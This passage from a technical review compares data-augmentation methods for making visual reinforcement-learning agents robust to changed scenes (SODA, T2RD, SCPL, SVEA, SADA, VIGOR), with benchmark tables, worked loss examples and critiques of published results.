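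The reason convolution left the agent less robust than no strong augmentation is unclear from the scores. SODA with convolution coped well with random colours in the control tasks. The failure may come from something specific to pushing, or from the camera and lighting changes, which convolution does not imitate. The agent scored normally in the training scene, so the problem was not apparent there.

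SODA did far better with overlay, keeping 85% of its training return with random colours and 65% with video backgrounds. It also beat the agent trained directly on overlay in all three conditions, but each difference is less than twice its standard error. Hansen and Wang concluded that SODA may suit real robots, but the evidence for that is one simulated task, in which the result depended heavily on the choice of transformation.

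### Task-relevant representation decoupling

SODA makes the features of clean and altered images agree, but it has no separate place for information that the policy should ignore. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds one in a method called T2RD, which keeps SODA's two branches and slow target copy but splits the projection's output into two vectors of 100 numbers. The "content" vector, μ, is meant to describe what the task depends on, such as the position of the limbs, and the "style" vector, ε, to hold the rest, such as the colours of the scene. The policy receives only the content vector.

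For each record, the target copy processes the clean image and produces content $\mu_t$ and style $\varepsilon_t$. The main network processes the altered image and produces content $\mu'_t$. T2RD then trains on three losses together:

$$L=\underbrace{\|\mu'_t-\mu_t\|^2}_{\text{consistency}}+100\,\underbrace{\|z_t-d(\mu'_t,\varepsilon_t)\|^2}_{\text{reconstruction}}+0.1\,\underbrace{\|\mu_{t+1}-P(\mu'_t,a_t)\|^2}_{\text{prediction}}$$

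Like SODA's, the consistency loss trains the encoder to extract the same content from an image of a walker in its usual scene and from the same image with a forest blended over it.

In the reconstruction loss, $z_t$ is the encoder's full description of the clean image. A small network, d, reconstructs $z_t$ from the content of the altered image and the style of the clean one. If the content includes information about the forest, it conflicts with the clean style and makes the reconstruction worse. The loss also penalises a collapse in which both vectors become constant, because d would then produce the same reconstruction for every image.

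The prediction loss uses another small network, P, to predict the content of the next clean image from the current content and the action. Wang and colleagues added it because a feature, such as the agent's shadow, can stay the same when the style changes and still be irrelevant. They argue that prediction helps to remove such features. That argument is incomplete, because a shadow moves with the body and is therefore also predictable from the action. Prediction favours features that follow the dynamics, and both a limb and its shadow do, so prediction by itself cannot distinguish them.

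The reconstruction loss alone does not determine which vector holds the agent's pose, because the style vector comes from the clean image and could carry some of the pose while still helping d rebuild the description. Reinforcement learning counters this because the policy and critic receive only the content vector and need the pose to perform well.

T2RD also changes the augmentation. For each batch, it chooses between overlay and random convolution with equal probability. Wang and colleagues retrained SODA with the same mixture and trained T2RD with overlay alone, which allows a comparison of the two changes. These are video_hard scores, each an average of five runs:

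| Task and method | Overlay only | Overlay or convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Finger-spin, SODA | 302 | 522 |
| Finger-spin, T2RD | 464 | 833 |
| Cart-pole swing-up, SODA | 429 | 481 |
| Cart-pole swing-up, T2RD | 519 | 725 |

On average over the two tasks, the mixture added 136 points to SODA and 288 to T2RD. Switching from SODA to T2RD added 126 points with overlay alone and 278 with the mixture. Each change therefore helped more when combined with the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that different augmentations can interfere, and that separating content from style lets T2RD benefit more from the variety. SODA users can also improve their results by mixing augmentations, without adding a network.

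Part of the equal mixture's advantage may come from tuning. Wang and colleagues tried five probabilities of choosing overlay and reported the results in the test conditions. In finger-spin with video_hard, the score was 833 at a probability of 0.5, 813 at 0.7, 651 at 0.3 and 459 at 0.1. Performance depends on the mixture, so the score at the chosen setting is probably slightly inflated.

Further tests support using a slow target copy, as T2RD and SODA both do. When Wang and colleagues replaced T2RD's slow copy with an exact copy of the current network, the video_hard score fell from 833 to 720 in finger-spin and from 725 to 680 in cart-pole swing-up. The agent still performed reasonably well, so the features had not collapsed. But T2RD has other safeguards against collapse, so this does not show that SODA would avoid collapse after the same change. Taking the target content from a clean next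 image mattered more. When it came from an altered next image, the scores fell to 609 and 519.

T2RD depends on separating content cleanly from style. Wang and colleagues note that this separation fails when appearance carries information, as when a robot has to recognise terrain by its texture. It would also fail with the red and blue discs if the augmentation changed their colours.

### How SODA's scores compare with later ones

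Later methods have outscored SODA. The table averages the published task scores for SODA, T2RD and two methods published between them, PIE-G (which uses a pretrained encoder) and SGQN.

| Method | Colours, hard | Video, easy | Video, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 826 | 810 | 442 |
| PIE-G | 896 | 835 | 680 |
| SGQN | 845 | 897 | 748 |
| T2RD | 924 | 900 | 703 |

The later methods improved on SODA most in video_hard, where it had the most room for improvement. Wang and colleagues describe T2RD as the state of the art, and it had the best score in nine of their 15 tests. But that count ignores the size of each lead. SGQN had a higher average in video_hard, mainly because it scored 739 on the walking task, where T2RD scored 444.

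The SODA scores quoted in later papers also need checking against the original. Hansen and Wang released shared code for SODA, PAD, RAD, CURL and SAC along with the benchmark, but later researchers often copy published scores. Wang and colleagues list SODA's walking score in video_hard as 312, but Hansen and Wang reported 381, the figure used in the average above. Wang and colleagues also give SODA's ball-in-cup score in video_easy as 857 in one table and 875, the original figure, in another. These errors don't change the ranking, but the 69-point error in the walking score is larger than many of the gains that papers in this field report.

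SODA's advantage on the robot arm did not carry over fully to other tasks. Wang and colleagues trained agents to reach a mark on a table and to put a peg in a box, then changed the colours or textures of the background. They averaged each agent's return over four test scenes:

| Task | SAC | SODA | Best other earlier method | T2RD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | −30.6 | −39.3 | 17.2 | 24.1 |
| Peg in box | −64.6 | 18.8 | 99.7 | 156.7 |

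SODA did better than SAC on the peg task but worse at reaching, the simpler of the two. The results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations for SODA of up to 83, so the reaching result shows only that SODA gave no reliable protection there, not that it did harm. These tasks were also simulated, and Wang and colleagues list tests on physical robots as future work.

Another line of work constrains the policy's actions as well as the encoder's features. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SCPL, which finds the pixels the critic is most sensitive to and blanks out the others. It trains the critic to give the same estimate with and without the blanked pixels, for both clean and altered images. It also trains the encoder to predict rewards and future features, and adds a KL penalty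 that keeps the policy's actions similar for the clean and altered versions of an image. Sun and colleagues report an average gain of 14% over earlier methods in video_hard.

They support the KL penalty with a bound on the loss of return when the appearance changes:

$$\text{return in training}-\text{return in the test}\ \le\ \frac{2\,\epsilon\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;D_{\text{KL}}^{\max}$$

Here ϵ is the largest absolute advantage of any action, and $D_{\text{KL}}^{\max}$ is the largest divergence, over all states, between the policy's action probabilities in the two conditions. If the actions stay the same, the return must too. But the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and ϵ = 1, it multiplies the divergence by 19,800, so a divergence of only 0.01 allows a loss of 198. If rewards never exceed 1 per step, the discounted return cannot exceed 100, and the bound rules nothing out. Experiments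 provide better evidence for the penalty. Sun and colleagues found that SVEA and SGQN chose noticeably different actions in the training and test scenes, and that SCPL's actions differed least. SODA has no such penalty, so even a small difference in features may change its policy's actions.

Later methods have surpassed SODA's scores, but some still use its central idea. T2RD includes a version of SODA's consistency loss, and Park and colleagues adapted the loss for VIGOR. *Dream to Generalize* (2025), which introduces an agent that learns a model of its environment, reports that SODA was the only earlier method in its comparison that did not perform poorly in video_hard.

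SODA can still beat newer methods under some kinds of change. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, degraded the camera image with rain, snow, haze, motion blur, noise, low light or compression, and switched between them about every five steps. On a cart-pole task, SODA scored 615 and SGQN 354, although SGQN is well ahead of SODA on the video_hard version of cart-pole swing-up. Fang and colleagues' own method repairs each image before the agent receives it. Its scores on DMControl-GB are not directly comparable with SODA's, because the repair network trained on images with that benchmark's distortions.

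## Deciding whether the actor or the critic sees augmented images

SODA uses strongly altered images only in a separate task for the encoder, not in policy learning. Two later methods drop the separate task. SVEA (stabilized Q-value estimation under augmentation, 2021) gives the altered images to the critic only, while SADA (stabilized actor-critic learning under data augmentation, 2024) gives them to both the actor and the critic. The choice matters most when the expected change moves things within the image, as when someone knocks the camera.

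### SVEA: altered images for the critic only

Hansen and colleagues designed SVEA to avoid two problems that arise when an agent trains only on altered images. One is the noisy learning target. The other, which they call over-regularisation, occurs when the critic has to fit so much variety that its estimates get worse for clean images too.

For each record (o, a, r, o′) in the replay buffer, SVEA does the following:

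1. It calculates one target, y, from the clean next image o′.
2. The critic estimates the value of action a twice, once from the clean image o and once from the altered image t(o).
3. Training moves both estimates towards y.
4. The actor trains on the clean image only.

The critic's loss is

$$L_{\text{SVEA}}=\alpha\big(Q_\theta(o,a)-y\big)^2+\beta\big(Q_\theta(t(o),a)-y\big)^2,\qquad y=r+\gamma\,Q_\psi(o',a')$$

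where a′ is the action the actor proposes for o′. The weights α and β are both 0.5 in most of the experiments. "Clean" images still receive a random shift of up to four pixels.

Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99 and the slow copy of the critic values the next step at 50, so y = 50.5. The critic's estimate is 48.5 for the clean image and 40.5 for the same image with a forest blended in. The loss is

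$$0.5\,(48.5-50.5)^2+0.5\,(40.5-50.5)^2=2+50=52$$

The slope of the loss is −2 for the clean estimate and −10 for the altered one, so an update moves the altered estimate five times as far. If one update moves each estimate by a tenth of its slope, they become 48.7 and 41.5, and the gap shrinks from 8 to 7.2. If SVEA had altered the next image as well, the target could have fallen to 40.6, and the poor estimate of 40.5 would have looked almost correct.

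The actor benefits indirectly because it shares the critic's encoder, which is trained only by the critic's loss. If the encoder learns to produce the same features with and without the forest, the actor will choose the same action for both images, even though it never trained on the forest. SVEA needs no extra networks because the critic can process the clean and altered images together in one larger batch.

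### How SVEA compares with SODA and DrQ

Hansen and colleagues tested SVEA on DMControl-GB, with five training runs for each of the five tasks. The table gives averages over the tasks. DrQ here uses one shifted copy of each image (K = M = 1) and no strong augmentation.

| Method | Colours, hard | Video, easy | Video, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 603 | 578 | 139 |
| SODA with random convolution | 850 | 583 | – |
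| SVEA with random convolution | 895 | 687 | – |
| SODA with overlay | 826 | 810 | 442 |
| SVEA with overlay | 889 | 848 | 468 |

SVEA did much better than DrQ everywhere, but its lead over SODA was small when both used overlay. Part of that lead may come from a difference in weak augmentation, because SVEA used random shifts while the SODA scores come from Hansen and Wang's original experiments, which used random crops. Without any strong augmentation, the agent with shifts scored 57 points more than the agent with crops in video_easy and 33 points more in video_hard. Both gaps are larger than SVEA's leads over SODA with overlay, which were 38 and 26 points respectively. SVEA's simplicity is therefore as strong a reason to choose it over SODA as its scores.

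SVEA also made learning more stable. Hansen and colleagues trained DrQ and SVEA on the five tasks with six strong augmentations, and SVEA learned faster in 27 of the 30 combinations. DrQ can reduce the instability by averaging over more copies of each image, but with random convolution it needed about six times as much computing time to learn as well as SVEA.

They then removed parts of SVEA on the walking task, again with random convolution:

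| Current image for the critic | Next image in the target | Return in training scene | Return with hard colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and altered (SVEA) | Clean | 833 | 760 |
| Clean and altered | Altered | 872 | 605 |
| Altered only | Clean | 596 | 569 |
| Altered only (DrQ with convolution) | Altered | 560 | 569 |
| Clean only (DrQ) | Clean | 892 | 520 |

Mixing clean and altered images had the larger effect in the training scene, where the agents without it scored about 250 points less. Altering the target did not lower the training return here. It lowered the return with new colours by 155 points, but that is only 1.7 times the standard error. In the published table, the third and fourth agents have identical test scores and standard deviations, so one entry may be a copying error.

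### SVEA with a vision transformer

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and learns how they relate, instead of sliding filters across the image as a convolutional network does. Hansen and colleagues replaced the convolutional encoder with a small transformer with about the same number of parameters, and trained it from scratch.

On the walking task, DrQ with the transformer scored 920 in the training scene but 94 with hard colours, where DrQ with a convolutional encoder scored 520. SVEA with the transformer scored 918 in training and 877 with hard colours. Without strong augmentation, the transformer overfitted far more than the convolutional network, and SVEA removed most of that overfitting.

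SVEA's score of 877 is also higher than the 760 it reached with a convolutional encoder, but this lead is again about 1.7 times its standard error, and it disappeared on a simulated robot arm. The table gives success rates over 25 test scenes that varied in camera position, colours, lighting and background.

| Method and encoder | Reach a mark | Follow a moving mark | Push a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
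| DrQ, convolutional | 60% | 69% | 26% |
| DrQ with all inputs altered, convolutional | 77% | 89% | 12% |
| SVEA, convolutional | 89% | 96% | 48% |
| DrQ, transformer | 14% | 16% | 5% |
| DrQ with all inputs altered, transformer | 67% | 82% | 7% |
| SVEA, transformer | 71% | 81% | 17% |

SVEA did better with the convolutional encoder than with the transformer in all three tasks. The transformer also took about six days to train on one graphics processor, compared with one day for the convolutional network. These results give little reason to prefer a transformer for a small encoder trained from scratch.

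The effect of augmenting all inputs depended on the difficulty of the task. The convolutional agent trained this way beat plain DrQ in the new scenes on both reaching tasks, even though it succeeded less often in the training scene (59% against 100% for a fixed mark). On the harder pushing task, it succeeded in only 13% of attempts in training, so it had little skill to carry over to new scenes.

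### Two objections to keeping the actor's images clean

SVEA depends on the encoder producing the same features for clean and altered images. Almuzairee and colleagues argue that this can fail in two ways.

The first concerns geometric changes. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position, so when an object moves in the image, its features move in the output. Suppose a filter marks the position of a bright object along a row of five pixels:

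| Image | Filter output |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0 1 0 0 0 |
| Dimmer light | 0 1 0 0 0 |
| Shifted two pixels to the right | 0 0 0 1 0 |

The encoder can learn to produce the same features for a dim object as for a bright one, but shifting the image still moves those features. SVEA's actor has learned only from clean images, where the position of the features indicates where the object really is. When the camera shifts, the actor therefore reaches for the wrong spot. Rotation is harder still, because it also changes the shapes that the filters respond to.

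Almuzairee and colleagues' claim that the output of a convolutional encoder cannot become invariant to geometric changes is too strong as a general rule. Averaging the features over the whole image would remove most of the effect of a shift, but it would also discard the positions that the agent needs in order to act. The encoders in these agents keep positions; the one that Hansen and colleagues used, for example, produces 32 feature maps with 21 × 21 positions each.

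As evidence for the claim, Almuzairee and colleagues measured how much trained agents' actions changed when they altered an image. SVEA's actions varied far more under geometric alterations than under photometric ones, although its critic had trained on both kinds. They also plotted the encoder's features in two dimensions for the walking task. Features from recoloured images largely overlapped with those from clean images, while features from rotated and shifted images were separate. SADA's encoder showed the same separation, so its better results do not come from invariant features. Such plots distort distances, so they are weaker evidence than the measured actions.

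The second objection also applies to photometric changes. After the shared encoder, the actor and the critic each have several layers of their own, and SVEA's loss requires only that the critic's final estimates agree. If blending in a forest image changes one of the encoder's features, the critic's layers can satisfy the loss by learning to ignore that feature. The actor's layers still use it and have not been trained on altered images, so the actor may choose a different action even though the critic has become robust to the change.

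### SADA: altered images for both networks

Almuzairee and colleagues therefore train the actor directly on altered images too. SADA keeps SVEA's critic loss and target, and changes the actor's loss to

$$L_{\text{actor}}=-\tfrac12\Big[Q_\theta\big(o,\pi(o)\big)+Q_\theta\big(o,\pi(t(o))\big)\Big]$$

where π(o) is the action the actor proposes for o. SAC's bonus for varied actions is left out here for simplicity. In the second term, the actor proposes an action from the altered image, but the critic judges that action from the clean one. This table shows where each method uses altered images:

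| Input | All inputs altered | SVEA | SADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next image, for the learning target | Altered | Clean | Clean |
| Current image, for the critic's prediction | Altered | Clean and altered | Clean and altered |
| Current image, for the actor's proposal | Altered | Clean | Clean and altered |
| Current image, for judging the proposal | Altered | Clean | Clean |

The following example shows why the critic should judge from the clean image. Suppose an action is a single number, and the critic's estimate for the clean image is

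$$Q(o,a)=50-10\,(a-1)^2$$

so the best action is 1. The actor proposes 0.9 for the clean image and 0.2 for a rotated copy. The critic values these actions at 49.9 and 43.6, so the loss is −46.75. The slope of Q is 2 at the first action and 16 at the second. Training therefore moves both proposals towards 1, and pushes the one for the rotated image eight times as hard.

Suppose the critic evaluated the second action from the rotated image and wrongly estimated the best action as −0.5. With the same curvature, the slope at 0.2 would be −14, and training would push the actor away from the correct action. This is most likely early in training, before the critic has learned to give consistent values.

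Hu and colleagues had identified this weakness in methods that alter every input. SADA avoids it because the critic's estimates from clean images guide both of the actor's proposals. Even with a consistent critic, altering every input acts on the actor like DrAC's KL penalty with the two distributions swapped. Hu and colleagues found this version less stable in practice because it also makes the policy more random.

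### The test on DMC-GB2

Almuzairee and colleagues built SADA on DrQ and trained it five times on each of the six DMC-GB2 tasks, for a million steps per run. During training, each image received one of six strong augmentations, with rotations of up to 180 degrees and shifts of up to 16 pixels. They gave each agent 100 attempts at every test set. They also trained versions of SADA with one part changed. In this table, "selective" means a network's update uses clean images where SADA does, and "naive" means all the inputs in that update are augmented.

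| Method | Actor | Critic | Geometric tests | Photometric tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADA | Selective | Selective | 690 | 658 | 674 |
| Naive actor augmentation | Naive | Selective | 410 | 581 | 496 |
| Naive critic augmentation | Selective | Naive | 358 | 312 | 335 |
| No critic augmentation | Selective | None | 655 | 432 | 543 |
| SVEA | None | Selective | 232 | 527 | 380 |
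| DrQ with all inputs altered | Naive | Naive | 217 | 246 | 231 |
| DrQ | None | None | 184 | 322 | 253 |

SADA's overall average is 77% higher than SVEA's, mostly because of the geometric tests, where it scored 458 points more. On the photometric tests it scored 131 more. Consistent with the first objection, SVEA scored only 48 points more than plain DrQ on the geometric tests, even though its critic had trained on rotated and shifted images. On the photometric tests it scored 205 more.

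The agent with no critic augmentation showed the opposite pattern, scoring 655 on the geometric tests, close to the full method, but only 432 on the photometric ones, which is worse than SVEA. This is probably because only the critic's loss trains the encoder. Without critic augmentation, the encoder never learns from altered images, so the actor's own layers must adapt to the features it produces. They can apparently learn to use features that have moved, but do less well when a photograph mixes new features with the old ones.

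Both naive versions scored lower because they replaced clean inputs with altered ones. When the critic judged the actor's proposals from altered images, the overall score fell from 674 to 496, mostly because of the geometric tests. Altering the learning target instead reduced it to 335. On the photometric tests, that agent scored 312, slightly less than DrQ with no strong augmentation.

### Training only on the expected kind of change

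These agents had to learn all six augmentations at once. Almuzairee and colleagues also trained agents on only the geometric augmentations or only the photometric ones, and tested each group on the matching half of DMC-GB2. The table compares the results. The averages for the separately trained agents were calculated here from the published task scores.

| Method | Geometric tests: trained on geometric only | Geometric tests: trained on all six | Photometric tests: trained on photometric only | Photometric tests: trained on all six |
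|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ with all inputs altered | 456 | 217 | 642 | 246 |
| SVEA | 331 | 232 | 668 | 527 |
| SADA | 705 | 690 | 752 | 658 |

Training on all six augmentations lowered every score, but SADA lost much less than the other two methods. Naive augmentation, which alters every input, worked almost as well as SVEA with photometric augmentation alone and better than SVEA with geometric augmentation alone. SVEA therefore has a large advantage over naive augmentation only when the training images are very varied, at least on these tasks.

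The benefit of leaving out unneeded augmentations depends on the expected change. On the photometric tests, SVEA trained only on photometric alterations scored 668, slightly more than SADA trained on everything (658). On the geometric tests, SVEA trained only on geometric alterations scored 331, while SADA trained on everything scored 690, so the choice of method mattered far more there. If the camera will stay fixed, rotating the training images makes learning harder for no benefit.

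Training with SADA can still be unstable. When Almuzairee and colleagues trained it on geometric alterations, it averaged 728 on the walking task under mild rotation, with a standard deviation of 369. Four good runs and one complete failure would give about that mean and spread. SADA's ball-in-cup scores vary in the same way, and so do some of SVEA's scores after photometric training.

Strong augmentation can also reduce performance when the environment changes only slightly. On the task where a two-legged figure has to run, plain DrQ scored 341 with mildly changed colours, while SADA, trained on all six augmentations, scored 252. SADA did better than DrQ when the colours changed strongly (239 against 178).

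### Meta-World and TD-MPC2

Almuzairee and colleagues also tested SADA on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They trained agents on five tasks with strong random shifts as the only strong augmentation, then tested the agents on heavily shifted images. The figures are success rates averaged over five runs.

| Task | DrQ | SVEA | DrQ with all inputs altered | SADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
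| Open a door | 2% | 28% | 51% | 59% |
| Unplug a peg | 2% | 32% | 33% | 70% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 3% | 42% | 76% | 74% |
| Put a ball in a basket | 0% | 18% | 48% | 75% |
| Push an object to a goal | 2% | 28% | 43% | 61% |
| **Mean** | **2%** | **30%** | **50%** | **68%** |

Augmenting every input beat SVEA on all five tasks, though by only one point on the peg task. For shifted images, training the actor on augmented inputs mattered more than keeping the learning target clean. SADA does both, and had the best result on four of the five tasks. However, the test images closely resemble the training augmentation, and actually moving the camera would also change the perspective.

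SADA can also be used with agents other than DrQ. Almuzairee and colleagues added it to the planning agent TD-MPC2 and report more stable training and a higher average score across all the DMC-GB2 tests. They published these scores only as a graph, so the size of the gain is hard to compare with those above.

### Choosing which network to augment

The table applies to agents that learn from scratch with a replay buffer. In every row, the learning target should be computed from a clean next image, and the critic should evaluate the actor's proposed actions using a clean current image.

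| Expected change | Which network should see altered images | Signs of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| New colours, lighting or textures | The critic at least, and preferably the actor too | With the critic alone, its estimates stay steady when the colours change but the actions do not. With the actor alone, returns fall when the colours change. |
| New background | Both, with overlay among the augmentations | As above. If the agent copes with new colours but not with new backgrounds, the augmentation may be the problem. |
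| Shifted or tilted camera | Both. The actor alone does nearly as well. | With the critic alone, the return in the training scene is normal but collapses when the picture tilts or slides. |
| Both kinds of change | Both | Good scores on one kind of change hide failures on the other. |
| No change in appearance | Neither, beyond small shifts | Strong augmentation slows learning or lowers the return in the training scene. |

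The choice of augmentation affects the score in every row that uses one. SVEA scored about the same with random convolution and overlay when the colours changed, but in video_easy it scored 161 points higher with overlay than with random convolution.

SADA is the safer default for a new project, since it had the highest average on both types of test and adds no networks to SVEA. SVEA is a reasonable choice when the camera is fixed and only the appearance will change. It is still a common baseline, and Wang and colleagues, for example, compared T2RD with it in 2026.

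A quick check can help to locate a fault. The researcher takes about a thousand stored images, alters each one, and compares the trained networks' outputs with those for the clean originals:

- If the critic's estimates and the actor's actions both change a lot, the agent has not learned to handle the alteration, and may need a weaker one or more training.
- If the estimates stay steady but the actions change, the robustness is confined to the critic, and the actor should train on altered images too.
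- If both stay steady but the agent still fails in the changed scene, the augmentation probably does not resemble the real change.

Steady actions are a good sign only if the return in the training scene is also high, because a policy that always takes the same action would pass the check.

These recommendations do not apply to large pretrained robot models. In *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, Grooten and Vanschoren (2026) found the opposite when fine-tuning vision-language-action models with PPO. Augmenting the critic alone could improve robustness, while augmenting the actor made training collapse.

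## Augmentation for agents that plan with a learned model

Most of the agents described so far choose an action directly from the current image. A model-based agent also learns to predict the results of its actions. These predictions start from the encoder's output for the current image, so if a new background changes that output, the error carries into every later prediction. VIGOR, a 2026 method from Park and colleagues, trains the encoder and the prediction model together to be less sensitive to such changes.

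### How the agent looks ahead

VIGOR builds on TD-MPC2, an agent from Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*. Its encoder turns an image into a feature vector z, and a dynamics model, d, predicts the next feature vector from z and an action. Other networks predict the reward and the value, and a small policy suggests actions. The agent never predicts images. It makes each decision as follows:

1. It encodes the current image.
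2. It draws several hundred short sequences of actions, some of them from the policy.
3. It predicts the features that would follow each action and gives each sequence a score.
4. It draws new sequences close to the best ones, and repeats this several times.
5. It carries out the first action of the resulting plan, then starts again with the next image.

The score adds the predicted rewards over H steps to the critic's estimate of everything after them:

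$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}R(z_h,a_h)+\gamma^{H}Q(z_H,a_H)$$

Suppose H is 3, γ is 0.99, each predicted reward is 1 and the final value is 40. The plan's score is 2.97 + 38.81 = 41.78. If wrong features lower the final value to 36, the score falls to 37.90, and the agent will prefer a worse plan that scores 40. If the features lowered every plan's score equally, the agent's choice would stay the same.

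### How a wrong first encoding can grow

If a new background shifts the encoder's output by 0.1, and each prediction step multiplies that error by L, the error can grow or shrink depending on L. With L = 1.3, it is 0.13 after one step, 0.22 after three and 0.37 after five. With L = 0.8, it falls to 0.03 after five steps.

The dynamics model also makes errors of its own. If the first error is $e_0$ and each prediction adds at most ε, then

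$$e_H\le L^{H}e_0+\varepsilon\,\frac{L^{H}-1}{L-1}$$

With ε = 0.02 and L = 1.3, the second term adds 0.18 after five steps, bringing the total to 0.55. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this the compounding-error problem and says that an agent may exploit the errors, since it searches for the plan that looks best.

In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) proposed predicting the result of a whole action sequence at once, so that no prediction feeds into another. This would not correct an error in the first encoding. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that multi-step predictions can also have larger errors, because the model has to learn a more complex relationship.

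Park and colleagues argue that compounding errors make model-based agents harder to protect from visual changes than model-free agents, but their scores give little evidence that model-based agents are much more vulnerable. In changed scenes, TD-MPC2 averaged 599 on DMControl tasks, and DrQ-v2, which has no learned model, averaged 626. On Robosuite, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, TD-MPC2 scored 40 and DrQ-v2 scored 41.

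*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that planning agents can be fragile. In a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block, changing the canvas colour cut the success rate of two models from 50.8% to 6%. However, the size of the prediction error correlated poorly with success, and the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped. One possible reason is that an error affects the agent's choice only if it changes which plan ranks first, and a small error may do this when a large one does not.

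### VIGOR's training procedure

VIGOR changes how TD-MPC2 trains and leaves its planning alone. Each update works on 256 short stretches of stored experience:

1. Every image gets a random shift of up to four pixels.
2. A random half of the stretches also get strong augmentation, an overlay with a = 0.5.
3. The encoder processes the first image of each stretch, and the dynamics model predicts the features for the next three steps, using the stored actions.
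4. Training moves each prediction towards the encoder's output for the real later image, with only a shift applied.
5. Training also moves the encoder's output for a strongly altered image towards its output for the weakly altered version.

Steps 4 and 5 use the two added losses:

$$L_{\text{DC}}=\big\|d(\hat z_t,a_t)-z^{w}_{t+1}\big\|^2,\qquad L_{\text{ES}}=\left\|\frac{z^{s}_t}{\|z^{s}_t\|}-\frac{z^{w}_t}{\|z^{w}_t\|}\right\|^2$$

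Here $z^w$ and $z^s$ are the encoder's outputs for the weakly and strongly altered images, and training treats $z^w$ as fixed. At the first step, $\hat z_t$ is the encoder's output, and after that it is the previous prediction.

The first loss, dynamics-level consistency (DC), replaces TD-MPC2's own prediction loss. It trains predictions from shifted and blended images towards the same target. If the target is (2, 1), a prediction of (2.1, 1) from a shifted image gives a loss of 0.01, and a prediction of (2.5, 1.2) from a blended image gives 0.29.

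The second loss, encoder-level stabilisation (ES), is SODA's loss without the projection, predictor and slow target copy. The DC loss alone could leave the first encoding wrong, because the dynamics model might learn to correct it a step later. This is a problem because the reward network, critic and policy also use the first encoding. Park and colleagues add that training on mixed images can make the encoder's output drift, which the ES loss counteracts.

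### Results in changed scenes

Park and colleagues trained each agent ten times in clean scenes on six DMControl tasks and four Robosuite tasks. The DMControl tests changed the colour of the agent's body, the background colour, the background video, the camera position, or the light's position, colour or movement. Each change had an easy and a hard version. The Robosuite tests combined several changes at three levels of difficulty.

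| Agent | Learned model | DMControl | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGOR | Yes | 777.6 | 131.8 |
| SRM | No | 752.0 | 91.8 |
| SVEA | No | 726.2 | 82.8 |
| SimGRL | No | 710.2 | 40.3 |
| HRSSM | Yes | 663.1 | 45.1 |
| DreamerV3 | Yes | 635.3 | 64.3 |
| DrQ-v2 | No | 626.1 | 41.0 |
| Dr. G | Yes | 623.7 | 54.0 |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | 599.1 | 40.2 |

VIGOR beat SRM, the next best agent, by 3.4% on DMControl and 43.6% on Robosuite. It had the highest mean on all ten tasks, but some leads were negligible, such as 746.0 against 745.7 on cart-pole swing-up.

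The mean also makes VIGOR's lead on Robosuite look more secure than it is. The lead was 16% by interquartile mean (58.7 against 50.5), and the 95% intervals overlapped. Nearly two thirds of VIGOR's total score came from one task, putting a peg in a hole, where it scored 332.6. It scored only 35.4 at lifting a cube and 15.5 at placing a nut on a peg, so it was far from reliable at either.

VIGOR came first or close to first for every kind of change on DMControl except background video. SimGRL, which also trains with overlay but has no learned model, did best on the hard version of the background video test. It scored about 0.79 on a normalised scale, while plain TD-MPC2 scored about 0.05. If only the background is expected to change around a robot, these results give no reason to switch to a planning agent.

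The camera-position test only slides the camera by a small amount. In a separate test, Park and colleagues rotated the camera by up to 27 degrees in the easy version and 72 in the hard one, and every agent's score dropped sharply. The agents had not trained on rotated images. In some of these views, the controlled object was out of frame, so no policy could have acted well from the image alone. SADA can include rotations and works with TD-MPC2, so it may suit a rotated camera better, but the comparison did not include it.

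VIGOR needed little extra experience to gain this robustness. On DMControl, it reached half of TD-MPC2's final training return after 412 episodes, while the next best agent, Dr. G, took 540. However, it trained more slowly in wall-clock time, mostly because it had to alter images. Over the first 24 hours, its normalised score was on average 0.17 below TD-MPC2's.

### Which parts of VIGOR matter

Park and colleagues tested what each part contributes by changing one part at a time on two DMControl tasks (cart-pole and reacher) and two Robosuite tasks (door opening and peg-in-hole).

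| Version | DMControl | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| Full VIGOR | 822.5 | 238.3 |
| Weak augmentation only | 690.2 | 113.4 |
| Strong augmentation only | 399.4 | 148.6 |
| Weak, then strong, on every image | 516.0 | 188.6 |
| Without the ES loss | 770.2 | 211.0 |
| Without the DC loss | 734.3 | 111.1 |
| Without either loss | 626.5 | 79.2 |

Applying strong augmentation to the whole batch cut the DMControl score to about 48% of full VIGOR's. The standard deviation was 412, larger than the mean, so some agents probably learned the tasks and others failed. On Robosuite, the same version scored 62% of full VIGOR's result and did better than weak augmentation alone.

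Park and colleagues attribute the DMControl result to errors that compound over the predictions, but the experiment does not isolate that cause. SVEA, which has no learned model, also gained from mixing clean and altered images, so part of the benefit of splitting the batch may be unrelated to planning.

VIGOR's scores also depended on the ratio of weakly to strongly altered stretches, and an equal split did best on both DMControl and Robosuite. With four weakly altered stretches for every strongly altered one, VIGOR kept 96% of its DMControl score but only 75% of its Robosuite score. With twice as many strong as weak, it kept 88% and 87%, respectively.

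The DC loss contributed more than the ES loss, especially on Robosuite, where removing it cut the score by more than half. The scores in the last row of the table equal those of plain TD-MPC2 on the same tasks, so that variant probably omits batch splitting as well as the losses and does not show what augmentation achieves without them.

VIGOR still generalised well overall when other strong augmentations replaced overlay, but the choice of augmentation affected how well it handled particular kinds of change. In Park and colleagues' breakdown, the version with random convolution handled new colours well but did much worse with background video, as SODA and SVEA had.

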